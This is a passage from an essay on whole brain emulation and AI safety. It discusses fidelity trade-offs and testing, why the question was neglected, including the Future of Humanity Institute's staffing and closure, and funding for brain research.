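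Linssen and Koene, who both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, explain why a standard is hard to set. Building an emulation involves many separate compromises, and most are matters of degree:

- Software that traces neurons misses some synapses. If synapses store memories, the missing ones could erase or distort part of what a person remembers. Running the software for longer finds more of them, but with diminishing returns.
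- A simulation advances in small steps of time. Halving the step usually improves accuracy but roughly doubles the computing required.
- Programs often store each number in 64 bits. Some brain models use 8 or fewer, which saves a great deal of memory across trillions of synapses.
- A model can divide a neuron into thousands of compartments or only a few. No established rule determines how many are enough.

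Any one of these compromises might do no noticeable harm, but Linssen and Koene warn that small effects can add up. They compare this to the genetics of intelligence, where researchers have found hundreds of places in the genome that each have a tiny influence. An engineer could therefore test every compromise separately, find nothing wrong, and still produce a copy that thinks differently from the original.

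Linssen and Koene propose to judge an emulation by its behaviour, using a minimum set of standardised tests that covers a wide range of skills. The tests would compare the emulation with either the original person or a typical brain. But to combine the scores into a single measure of fidelity, someone must decide how much each test counts. For example, one emulation might score 95 for memory and 70 for self-control, and another 75 and 90. If memory counts for 70% and self-control for 30%, the first scores higher overall, by 87.5 to 79.5. If the weights are swapped, the second scores higher, by 85.5 to 77.5. Linssen and Koene expect different people to choose different weights. Someone who wants to go on living as an emulation may care most about keeping memories, while someone who plans to give the emulation power over an AI project should care more about self-control and honesty.

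Tests of skill also don't settle how trustworthy an emulation must be. Mineault and colleagues answer that it need only be safer than the alternatives. That is reasonable, but it means the standard changes with every new AI system. An emulation of middling reliability might have been safer than the AI that people imagined in 2011. People disagree about how safe today's systems are, so they could agree about everything an emulation would do and still disagree about whether it meets the standard now.

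### Who was paid to work on it

For most of this period, the Future of Humanity Institute was the obvious place to study this question, but in its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Sandberg recalls that they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, and that they sometimes did less relevant research to pay the bills. A paper on whether copied brains would make AI safer draws on neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, and it wasn't an obvious fit for journals in any of those fields.

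The institute then turned to AI itself. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and later started a programme on AI governance, which became a separate organisation in 2021. Sandberg says the institute typically developed a neglected topic until others could take it over. Nobody took over the safety question for emulation, though neuroscientists and microscope builders continued the engineering.

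Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. According to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money or hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The closure removed a place where somebody might have taken up the question again. It can't explain why so little came out before then, because the institute's own papers on emulation date from 2013 and 2014, years before the restrictions on fundraising and hiring.

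Hilton wrote his article as a profile for 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. The charity labels the profile "Exploratory" and lists the problem as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. Hilton was fairly confident that research on governing emulations could be important, but unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good. He thought a better answer could be extremely valuable and was "not aware of anyone" working on it full time. He adapted his list of considerations from Bostrom's book.

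Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably below 5,000 even when everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software is included. Nearly all of them are trying to build something or understand the brain, and many have reason to be careful about what they say. Davy Deng, another doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, finds that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while in Boston he tends to get suspicious looks. A young neuroscientist who hopes for a university post may prefer to call the work connectomics and not mention AI risk.

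Money for brain research is easier to find. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the year, reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade, or about $60 million a year, on research into how the brain produces conscious experience, thought and intelligent behaviour. At a salary of $200,000 a year, a full-time researcher on emulation safety would cost about a third of one per cent of that annual budget.

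### Perhaps it wasn't important enough

People may also have had a good reason to neglect the subject. A commenter on the forum post *Digital people could make AI safer* argued against focusing on digital people because they seemed a long way off, while AI might arrive very soon. The memo on the AI transition reports that basically everyone who has thought about it expects AGI to come first. If they are right, a safety researcher with a free year should spend it on language models, whose faults already cause trouble and whose developers can act on the results.

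This explains recent years well. If readers had concluded that emulation would come too late, one would expect a drop in comments like the one from 248 to two. The same explanation covers why davidad and others who were once seriously interested moved on.

This explanation works less well for the early 2010s, when a quarter of those who answered the Oxford survey thought the first human-level machine intelligence would be an emulation, and the Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on the subject. The lack of anything to test was not decisive either, because AI safety researchers had no AGI to test. According to Sandberg, people at the Oxford institute still wrote papers on how to confine an AI, how to make one accept interruption, and how competition between AI projects might lead them to neglect safety. Someone could have analyzed Bostrom's two transitions in the same way, stating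 the assumptions and giving a range of values for each probability. The few people able to do it apparently thought AI built from scratch was more urgent, and given how AI has developed since, they were probably right.

But spillover could do harm even if emulation arrives too late to help. Astera and Flourish have together raised or promised about $1.1 billion to study how brains produce intelligence. There is therefore a stronger case than in 2011 for working out which findings would be dangerous, even if there is less reason to race to build an emulation.
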